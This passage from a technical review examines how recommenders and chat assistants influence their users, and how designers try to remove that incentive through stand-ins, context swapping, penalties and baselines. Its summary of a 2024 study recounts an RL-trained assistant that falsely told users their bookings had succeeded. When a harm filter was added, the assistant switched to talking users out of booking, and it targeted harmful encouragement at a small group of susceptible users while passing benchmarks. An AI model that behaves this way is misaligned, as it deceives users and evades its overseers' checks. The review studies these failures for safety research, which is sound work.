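Avin and colleagues note that linear models avoid the problem. Suppose the site earned half a unit for frequent visits and half a unit for the taste, whether or not they occurred together. The score would then be 1/2 in both populations, because the average of a sum doesn't depend on which users have both.

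In a simulator, the designer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once under each action, and record both responses. Farquhar and colleagues compute their objective this way. The resulting score is right for the simulator but may be wrong for real users, because a simulator built like the first population and one built like the second would both match every experiment.

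Bounding the score requires fewer assumptions. In the example, experiments alone limit it to between 0 and 1/3, and the two populations show that it can equal either bound. A recommendation that also earned more than 1/3 per user directly would therefore beat the default whichever population the designer had, but whether one that earned 0.1 would do so depends on the population.

Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, derive bounds of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes. They also study a substitute effect that can be identified from data, in which a random draw from the variable's distribution replaces the unobservable value. In the example, the draw would come from all users' visits under the default, giving a score of 2/9. In simulations with 320 settings, the substitute effect had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases,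 depending on the scenario, and ranked causal paths in the wrong order of importance in 15% to 56%. These rates describe difficult cases, because they deliberately chose non-linear settings in which an effect could help some people and harm others. The error rates depended heavily on the correlation between a variable's two counterfactual values, which cannot be estimated from any data.

### Replacing the state instead of subtracting its effect

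In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace Z_ā with a stand-in. They propose three.

| Stand-in for the delicate state | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Baseline policy: how the state would evolve under some trusted policy | A simulation of the whole system |
| Assumed drift: a rule for how the state changes by itself | Knowledge of how the state usually evolves |
| Frozen state: the value at the time of the decision | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

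They regard the first as the most principled and the other two as heuristics. All three can be inaccurate. They argue that each still removes the control incentive because the stand-in doesn't depend on the action, so no path leads from the action through the delicate state to the score.

In the panda example, a site that replaces the state still shows cats even if it wrongly believes that users with unchanged tastes click on panda posts 30% or 49% of the time, instead of 40%. Making users like pandas would not raise its score, because replacing the state leaves no reward for influence in the objective. Subtracting an estimate of the influence fails when the estimate is about a quarter too low, because the objective still rewards whatever influence the estimate misses.

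To remove a learner's incentive to influence its data, a designer only needs a stand-in that the learner's action can't change, not the effect along one path that path-specific objectives seemed to require as an input. This is a serious objection to the view that a learner can remove its influence only as accurately as it can estimate it, but it applies only to the incentive, not to the influence itself or the quality of the service.

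Suppose the site's stand-in gives panda posts a 55% chance of a click. Five panda posts then score 1.16, more than the cats, so the site shows pandas and users' tastes change exactly as they would under a manipulative recommender. The site chose pandas because it misjudged what users already liked, not because its score rewarded changing their tastes. The reason matters if the site later corrects its estimate, but until then the effect on users is the same.

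The stand-in must also be independent of the action in practice, even indirectly. A site might estimate the natural drift in tastes from its own logs and update the estimate every month. This month's recommendations would then affect next month's estimate, and a training process that compared results over several months could reward recommendations for changing the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues add that the stand-in shouldn't depend on the agent's current policy, because otherwise the usual guarantees that training will converge would no longer apply.

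### Predictions for combinations that never occur

Even a correct stand-in fails if the agent's predictions don't depend on it. Armstrong and Gorman describe a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon. The new player loses, concludes that the opponent won because of the weapon, and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of weapons had not changed.

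This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy one that is no better. The player learns the same skills from either match, and only their ranking of the weapons differs. But if the flashy weapon is a mace, a player who loses to it learns something about using maces and also comes to overrate them. The system then has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces but still ranked the weapons as before, and its data contain no such player.

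Two predictors fit the data equally well. One predicts purchases from the player's ranking, so restoring the original ranking removes the incentive. The other predicts them from the player's skills, so restoring the ranking changes nothing and the system still chooses the opponent with the mace. This is a failure of overlap, because the designer needs players with the same skills but different rankings to tell the predictors apart. Armstrong and Gorman add that if a few such players exist, they may be very unusual. An artist might buy the mace for its looks rather than its power, and the system would then use the artist's behaviour to decide how to treat every player.

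An objective that ignores part of an agent's influence can also lead the agent to pursue rewards that this influence makes impossible. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, proposed an early version of the same idea, and a reader replied with a counterexample. In effect, an opponent always copies the agent's move, and the agent earns 1 only if the two moves differ, so its real reward is always 0. If the objective ignores the agent's effect on the opponent and treats the opponent's move as an independent coin flip, the agent expects 0.5 from choosing at random.

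### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a very small simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the stand-in holds it fixed. For comparison, the researchers also calculated each agent's reward with an 11-point penalty for pushing.

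| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific objective | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific objective, 10% random actions | Usually the long path, but the short one if it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent's calculation holds the person's position fixed on the path, so the short path has no value and the agent gains nothing by pushing the person. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short path, because each new decision starts from the person's current position. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage because the agent adapts to changes in the delicate state without having a reason to cause them.

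The objective makes the agent indifferent to the person's position, but it doesn't stop the agent from pushing the person. The stated payoffs include no penalty for delay, so pushing the person and then taking the long path scores 1, the same as taking the long path straight away. Both are optimal, so an optimal agent could still push the person. The researchers acknowledge that a penalty for pushing would work better in a world this simple. Their method is meant for states such as political beliefs, for which nobody can write down the right penalty.

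Indifference is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. Stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it. The content that best suits a user's present views might also be the most likely to radicalize them, in which case an agent that only tries to please would cause harm. Everitt similarly conceded, in reply to Armstrong and Gorman, that an agent without a control incentive can still influence a state as a side effect. He and his colleagues added "instrumental" to the term to make this clearer.

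### How a hidden incentive returns

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender in which both kinds of influence occur, with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender shows an article to a user, that user type becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in the article, and its interest in similar articles rises. A small neural network learns to predict which article each user will click on. Ordinary training uses only the current click, so it does not reward the network for changing users in ways that would help it later.

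The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. Twenty recommenders ran in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and after every ten steps the least accurate fifth became copies of the most accurate fifth. This selection favors recommenders whose earlier choices made their users easier to predict. An operator who chooses among saved versions of a model by their error after deployment is selecting in a similar way.

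Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of user types also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. At the same level of accuracy, recommenders under selection caused more change than ordinary ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about training methods and not about how readers respond to news.

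The same pattern had appeared in a simpler test, based on a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should always defect, and nearly all did when there was no selection. With selection, large populations often learned to cooperate, although each agent's own training still ignored future rewards. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it shows that the agents were giving up immediate reward for reward in later rounds, which the designer had tried to prevent.

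### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, requires no estimate of the effect and no stand-in. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner changes its environment for later benefit, that benefit goes to the competitor that occupies that copy next, so selection no longer favours the learner that made the change. There must be more copies than steps between rounds of selection, or a learner could return in time to benefit from its own earlier changes. The copies must also not affect one another.

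In the simple tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also worked for Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With a particular starting point, Q-learning learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs even without selection. This happened because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to see higher rewards when it cooperates. With swapping, no run ended with mostly cooperation.

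In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under selection. The copies start with identical users but diverge during training, so behaviour that suits one copy may not suit the next. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the change in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests changed more than without it. A real service that rotated models among separate groups of users would face the same difficulty, since the groups would gradually diverge.

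### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test their own objective, treating users' interests as delicate and loyalty as robust. They changed only the score used for selection, not each recommender's training, and calculated that score with a stand-in for users' interests. The frozen version used the interests users had at the start. The baseline policy recommended articles at random, and the assumed drift made each user type's favourite topic slightly more popular at every step.

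Over 2,000 steps and 100 repetitions, all three stand-ins slowed the change in interests by similar amounts, though the baseline policy slowed it slightly more than the other two. None meaningfully reduced accuracy or affected the growth of loyalty, and they increased training time by less than 15%. The similar results support the claim that a crude stand-in can remove an incentive, at least where the designers wrote the simulation and so knew which variables to replace.

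But interests kept drifting under all three, and they drifted even when the recommender chose every article at random. The reason is the rule that Krueger and colleagues wrote for users' interests. Let w be the list of a user type's interests and e the list with a 1 for the article shown and 0 elsewhere. Each showing changes the interests to

$$w' = \frac{w + 0.003\,e}{\lVert w + 0.003\,e \rVert}.$$

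A user type with equal interest in all ten topics starts at about 0.32 for each. After 100 showings of one topic, its interest in that topic is about 0.56 and its interest in each of the others is about 0.28. This calculation does not depend on the recommender's objective. Random recommendations also change users' interests. On average they pull every user type towards equal interest in all topics, so a designer who uses them as the default is choosing that direction of change.

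An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, so it shows the same topics more often and changes their interests faster than a random one does. In this simulation, good predictions are a cause of the drift in interests, and removing the recommender's incentive to cause drift can't reduce it below the level that good predictions produce. A designer who wants less drift than that has to limit or penalize the change directly, which requires knowing how large it is.

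## What a wrong effect model does to penalties and counterfactual targets

A designer who penalizes a change in users' tastes, or subtracts it from a training target, has to estimate that change with an effect model. The model will be wrong to some degree, and how much harm the error does depends on the kind of error and on how the training objective uses the estimate.

### How an error becomes an incentive

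Suppose a recommender chooses how heavily to promote one type of video. Each unit of promotion a earns d by showing people videos they already want, and c by changing their tastes. Promotion also has a cost that grows with its square, so the recommender maximizes

$$(d + c)\,a - \frac{a^2}{2}.$$

Its best choice is a = d + c. If it gained nothing from changing tastes, it would choose a = d.

The designer now subtracts ĉa, an estimate of the gain from influence. The best choice becomes a = d + c − ĉ, so the remaining incentive equals the error in the estimate, c − ĉ. In the table, d and c are both 1, and legitimate value is what the recommender earns by serving existing tastes, minus its costs.

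| Estimate ĉ | Promotion chosen | Legitimate value |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong sign) | 3 | −1.5 |
| 0 (no cut) | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

An estimate of 0.5 leaves half of the incentive in place, while an estimate of 1.5 rewards the recommender for pushing the other way by withholding videos that people want. But a moderately wrong estimate is much better than no cut. The lost value is (c − ĉ)²/2, so an error of 0.1 reduces the value by only 0.005, or 1% of what the recommender could deliver.

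A learner with many options will tend to choose the ones whose influence the designer has underestimated. Suppose 100 recommendations serve users equally well, and the estimates of their influence are right on average, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.2. The learner picks the recommendation with the largest underestimate, which is about 0.5 on average. Estimates that are unbiased across all the options can therefore be badly biased for the one the learner picks. The stand-ins that Farquhar and colleagues use avoid this particular problem, because they leave no reward for influence in the objective.

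A penalty of λ(ĉa)², where λ is a weight that the designer sets, works differently. The recommender then chooses

$$a = \frac{d + c}{1 + 2\lambda\hat c^{\,2}}.$$

If the effect model misses the influence, ĉ is zero and the penalty does nothing, however large λ is. Because the penalty squares the estimated influence, it is unaffected by a wrong sign, which would have made things worse under subtraction. However, the penalty discourages all promotion, including promotion that only serves existing tastes. With ĉ = c = 1 and λ = 0.5, the recommender chooses correctly when d is 1. But it chooses 2 instead of 3 for videos that people want more (d = 3), and 0.5 instead of 0 for videos that nobody wants yet (d = 0). The correct weight is 1/(2cd), so the designer needs to know the legitimate value d as well as the influence c.

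### Influence that moves to another channel

An effect model can also be right about one kind of influence and blind to another. Suppose a learner can influence users through two channels, which earn 1 and 0.9 per unit of effort, and its costs depend on total effort:

$$e_1 + 0.9\,e_2 - \frac{(e_1 + e_2)^2}{2}.$$

Without a cut, the learner puts one unit of effort into the first channel and none into the second. The designer measures only the first channel and penalizes effort there. A penalty below 0.1 per unit reduces that effort slightly. Above 0.1, the second channel gives a higher return, so the learner puts 0.9 units of effort into it and none into the first.

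A penalty of 1, which is correct for the first channel, therefore removes all of the measured influence but only 10% of the effort. If a unit of effort does at least 12% more harm through the second channel than through the first, the penalty makes users worse off. The learner switches channels because the two compete for something limited, such as places on a page or turns in a conversation. If they didn't compete, the learner would use both from the start, and penalizing one would leave its use of the other unchanged.

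*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes such a switch in a language model. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get good ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the users couldn't see, and they tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations it judged harmful. With the filter, the assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

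The filter judged harm and didn't estimate influence, but it acted like a penalty on one channel. Williams and colleagues considered the new behaviour harder to detect than the lies. They tried several versions of the filter, including one that gave the judge a list of principles and one that trained the assistant against the rejected conversations. These versions often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

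Influence can also move from one group of users to another. In a second setting, people discussed problems such as substance abuse with the assistant, and only 2% of them rated harmful encouragement highly. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were the same as before training.

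A penalty based on average influence would barely change when the influence is concentrated on a few users. If the assistant raises the chance of a harmful choice by 50 percentage points among 2% of users, the average rises by one point, which could take tens of thousands of cases to detect. The experiment used simulated users, so it doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it does show that a model can learn to identify them during training even if they are rare.

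### When the level is too high and the slope too low

A counterfactual target depends on the level of the effect, while an incentive depends on its slope. A single fitted model can overestimate one and underestimate the other. The coin's true effect is 0.1θ + 0.1θ², but a forecaster who fits a straight line over the full range of forecasts estimates it as 0.175θ.

Suppose she wants to publish the chance of heads without influence, which is 0.5. After each round she subtracts the estimated effect from the outcomes and refits. She settles where

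$$\theta = 0.5 + 0.1\,\theta + 0.1\,\theta^2 - 0.175\,\theta,$$

which gives about 0.487. At that forecast the true effect is 0.072 and her line gives 0.085, so she subtracts too much. The true slope there is 0.197, but her line has a slope of 0.175. The line overstates the level and understates the slope for every forecast between 0.375 and 0.75, which includes all those she has any reason to publish.

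If she follows the gradient of performative risk and subtracts her estimate of the influence term, she would stop at the stable point, 0.595, with the correct slope. Her fitted slope is too low, so she stops at 0.601, about 15% of the way from the stable point to the performative optimum at 0.634. Her fitted line therefore leaves part of the incentive in place, even though it overcorrects the target.

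| Forecasts explored | Fitted slope | Corrected target settles at (should be 0.500) | Gradient with influence subtracted stops at (should be 0.595) | Share of the shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.175 | 0.487 | 0.601 | 15% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.1375 | 0.507 | 0.606 | 29% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1075 | 0.523 | 0.611 | 42% |

Exploring only forecasts up to 0.5 gives the most accurate target of the three, but removes less of the incentive than exploring the full range. So the forecaster can't choose the better effect model until she knows whether she will use it for a penalty or a counterfactual target.

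General guarantees don't settle this, because they mostly concern levels rather than slopes. The misspecification error that Lin and Zrnic define limits how far the fitted risk can be from the true risk, but it doesn't limit the difference between their slopes. For example, an estimated effect could be within 0.005 of the truth at every forecast, but if the error fluctuates quickly enough, the slope could still be wrong in places by 0.2, which is nearly as large as the coin's whole slope at the stable point.

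*Algometrics* gives a similar contrast for effects estimated from random actions. If the true response differs from a straight line by at most ρ, the error in the estimated risk grows roughly in proportion to ρ, but the bias in the estimated coefficients can be of order ρ/λ, where λ measures how much the actions varied. For actions with a standard deviation of 0.05, λ is at most 0.0025. At that maximum, a misfit of 0.001 could bias the coefficients by up to about 0.4, ignoring constants. Smaller perturbations therefore leave the estimated coefficients more exposed to bias from a wrong formula, as well as noisier.

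Even a perfect estimate of the level doesn't remove the incentive if the forecaster is rewarded for her score after publication. If she subtracts the true effect from each outcome and then picks the forecast with the lowest error on the corrected outcomes, she would publish about 0.516. Subtracting the average effect moves the target back to 0.5, but a biased coin is easier to predict than a fair one, so she still gains by biasing it. To reach 0.5, she also has to refit without crediting her forecast for the flips it caused.

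### Changes that would have happened anyway

Comparing users before and after deployment attributes every change in between to the model. Suppose people become interested in gardening each spring. For each unit of promotion, a recommender gets a reward of 1 from showing users gardening videos they want and 0.5 from increasing their interest, while the season adds another 0.5 to the estimated influence. The designer therefore subtracts 1 instead of 0.5, and the recommender sets promotion to a = 0.5, half of what would serve its users best.

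In autumn the comparison can instead underestimate the effect. If promotion keeps interest steady when it would otherwise have fallen, the comparison shows no change. The designer then subtracts nothing, and the recommender still has its full incentive to keep people's interest up.

Researchers who study side effects face the same problem, because penalizing an agent for changing its surroundings requires a baseline to compare with. The simplest baseline is the starting state, but *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) points out that this choice penalizes ordinary changes such as the movement of a clock's hands. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) shows that this baseline can also lead an agent to interfere with changes it did not cause. For example, a recommender deployed in winter with this baseline would try to stop gardeners'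 interests from changing in spring.

An inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. It allows for natural change, but it also gives the agent a reason to undo its own good work. In the standard example, an agent earns a reward for saving a vase and then breaks it, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Similarly, a health app could collect its reward for helping someone quit smoking, then lower its penalty by leading that person back to cigarettes.

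Both papers describe a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step and so removes the reason to undo earlier effects. On its own, it undercounts lasting effects. In the earlier example of promoted videos, a comparison one week ahead would count only 0.02 of an effect that totals 0.4 over all later weeks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* handles delayed effects by simulating what would follow from each state if the agent then did nothing. The designer needs an effect model for that simulation too.

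Doing nothing may not be safe either, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues for both kinds of inaction baseline. The model may also have already influenced the baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if an AI system turned him into a believer. If the designer first records Bob's preferences after this change, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If Bob later lost interest by chance, the policy would draw him back in. Retraining on his latest preferences might not help, because as a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

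Using the preferences Bob would have developed without the system avoids this, if anyone can still estimate them. But it gives no credit for helping people change in ways they would welcome, which is the purpose of a therapy or teaching assistant. The same paper considers forbidding any departure from the natural course of preferences, but in most of its examples the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. A more accurate effect model would not solve this, because the designer would still have to decide which changes to use as the comparison and which to allow.

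### A learned model of recommender users

The fullest test of an influence penalty that relies on a learned effect model is from Carroll and colleagues (2022). They simulated users so they could compare the learned model's estimates with the truth. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, and most predictably near 270. With random recommendations, preferences mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximize long-run engagement moved them to 270 instead, because predictable users were easier to engage.

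The effect model was a small neural network trained on 7,500 sequences of ten recommendations and choices. The data didn't include users' preferences, so the network estimated them from past behaviour. It was trained to predict each user's next choice from those estimates, using a formula for how preferences lead to choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers had the network predict a choice, added that choice to the user's history, and repeated the process.

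They scored every recommender by rating its chosen items against three sets of preferences: the user's preferences at the time, the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have had after random recommendations. The first rating is called engagement. The unpenalized recommender maximized engagement alone, and the penalized one maximized the sum of all three ratings.

When the researchers trained both on the true simulated users, the penalty raised the total from 6.33 to 16.05 but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that would be a serious loss for a business. An unpenalized recommender that looked only one choice ahead had a total of 9.69, so shortening the horizon helped, but much less than the penalty did.

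In practice, a designer would have to train and evaluate recommenders on the learned model, since nobody has access to users' true preferences. The table compares the learned model's estimates with the truth.

| Recommender | True total | Estimated total | True score by random-recommendation preferences | Estimated score by the same preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
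| Unpenalized, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Penalized, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

The learned model made the unpenalized recommender trained on it look more than twice as good as it was. It also gave a positive score on a safety measure where the true score was negative. Yet both penalized recommenders scored far above both unpenalized ones in both the estimated and true results. Only the two penalized recommenders swapped places in the ranking, and their true totals differed by only about 0.5. This is the clearest evidence that an inaccurate effect model can still help remove a recommender's influence on its data. A designer who chose the recommender with the highest estimated total would have done well, but one who approved any recommender with a positive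 estimated safety score would have approved the wrong ones.

The errors fit two of the mechanisms above. The learned model was most accurate for the penalized recommenders, which stayed close to the effects of random recommendations. Half of the model's training data came from a policy that behaved almost randomly, and the rest from random choices among narrower selections. None of it came from a recommender that steadily moved users in one direction, so the model probably had to extrapolate most for the unpenalized recommenders. The model also overestimated the unpenalized recommender by more when that recommender had trained on it (by 3.8 instead of 2.6), as one would expect if the recommender had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. With so few recommenders to compare, this evidence is only suggestive.

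Several features of the experiment made estimation easier than it would be in practice. The data included a policy much like the baseline, each recommender chose among only six kinds of selection, and the researchers knew the true formula for users' choices. In a separate test with a wrong formula, the estimated preferences remained fairly accurate, while predictions of users' choices got worse, which a designer could observe. But the researchers acknowledge that different preferences can sometimes produce the same choices, so accurate predictions of choices don't prove that the estimated preferences are right.

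Carroll and colleagues also considered users whom earlier recommenders had already influenced. They trained a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and a third to simulate what would have happened from there under random recommendations. The penalty depends on this kind of estimate, which was somewhat less accurate than ordinary forecasts of future preferences.

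### Language models as stand-ins for users

Developers of chat assistants can use a second language model as the effect model by having it play the user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how well training against such a simulated user carries over to people. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same, and then had 283 people compare the results.

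An assistant trained against a model told to act as a user earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulated user had learned from real people's messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time. On a benchmark of real requests, giving the role-playing model varied personalities helped somewhat. Using a larger model helped only when the simulator had learned from real messages.

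The experiment measured the assistants' quality, not their influence on people, so it is only indirect evidence about influence penalties. Still, a penalty calculated from simulated conversations relies on the same simulated users. Suh and colleagues suggest a useful check, testing each assistant with simulated users it didn't train with. Assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the simulator based on real messages, while the assistant trained with that simulator also did well with the role-playing models.

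*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks and found a similar gap. The best simulated user scored 76.0 on a 0-to-100 index of how closely behaviour and feedback resemble those of real people, while people scored 92.7.

One team has used a language model's estimate of influence directly in training. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had one model try to persuade another to view a house. A language model estimated what the buyer believed about each feature of the house, and the researchers measured how much further from the truth those beliefs were at the end than at the start. Over n statements by the seller, this "belief misalignment" is

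$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big),$$

where φ lists the true features and b₀ and b_n are the buyer's estimated beliefs before and after the conversation. In 60 conversations from four tasks, the measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was, higher than any of the four other measures they tried.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep the measure low. The trained model scored 0.11 on it, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-following version. Its task success score was 0.40 instead of 0.53. The researchers don't consider that a significant sacrifice, and scores varied widely between conversations, but it is a drop of about a quarter.

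Training and evaluation used the same measure, so we can't tell from the result whether the seller became honest or learned to mislead in ways the estimated beliefs didn't reflect. The correlation with human ratings doesn't rule out the second possibility, because it came from conversations with models that hadn't been trained against the measure. The booking experiment is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Testing for it would require human ratings of conversations with the trained seller.

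Unlike most influence penalties, the measure counts only changes away from the truth, so a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake is not penalized, and the buyer's starting beliefs don't have to be a good standard. This works for beliefs about the size of a house, but not for a user's tastes, which have no true value to compare them with.

Developers can also measure influence on people directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) asks participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and compares the change with the change in people who read fixed information cards, which serve as the default output. This method needs no simulated user, but it measures only the model that people talked to. Training needs estimates for thousands of slightly different models, so a developer would more realistically use human studies to check a learned estimate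 occasionally.

### Intervals, fresh estimates and small updates

A designer who is unsure of the estimate can use an interval instead of a single value. In the promotion example, suppose the gain from influence could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 guarantees that the recommender has no incentive to promote videos for their effect on tastes. But if the true gain is 0.5, the recommender stops promoting the videos and loses all the legitimate value. Subtracting the midpoint loses at most a quarter of that value, but could leave an incentive of 0.5 to influence tastes. Which end of the interval to use depends on whether the designer worries more about influence or poor service.

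An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow here because it leaves out misspecification. If the coin forecaster fits her straight line to 100,000 flips over the full range, her 95% interval for its slope runs from about 0.170 to 0.180. That interval contains neither the slope she needs to remove the incentive at the stable point, 0.219, nor the slope she needs to recover the right target at a forecast of 0.5, which is 0.15. She has to use judgement to decide how much to widen the interval, as with the radius in Xue and Sun's method.

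Estimating the effect again after each update keeps the estimate close to the current model, but this can still go wrong if each update is large. Suppose influence becomes more effective as promotion increases, so that the recommender gains a²/4 from it at promotion level a, while d is still 1. The designer measures the gain per extra unit of promotion, a/2 at the current level, and sets the next round's penalty per unit to that amount. If promotion is now 1.5, the penalty is 0.75, and the recommender cuts promotion to 0.5. The next penalty is only 0.25, so promotion returns to 1.5. It keeps alternating between these levels and never reaches the correct level of 1. If influence grew any faster with promotion, the swings would get larger.

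Smaller updates solve that problem. If the recommender moves only a tenth of the way towards its new best choice each time, promotion falls from 1.5 to 1.4, then to 1.32, and approaches 1. The estimate doesn't have to be right for distant models, because no single update goes far from the data.

But the effects of small updates are hard to measure. Near the coin's stable point, raising the forecast by 0.1 changes the chance of heads by about two percentage points, and the forecaster needs roughly 4,000 flips at each forecast for the difference to reach two standard errors. For a change of 0.01, she needs about 400,000.

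If the designer resets the baseline at every update, the system could also move users' tastes a long way through small changes that never trigger a penalty. To catch this, an operator could keep a random group of users on a fixed default and compare everyone else with them. That comparison measures the total effect since the group began, including slow changes that a series of short experiments would miss. It doesn't show how users would have developed without any recommender, since the default influences them too, and it doesn't measure changes that models caused before the group began.
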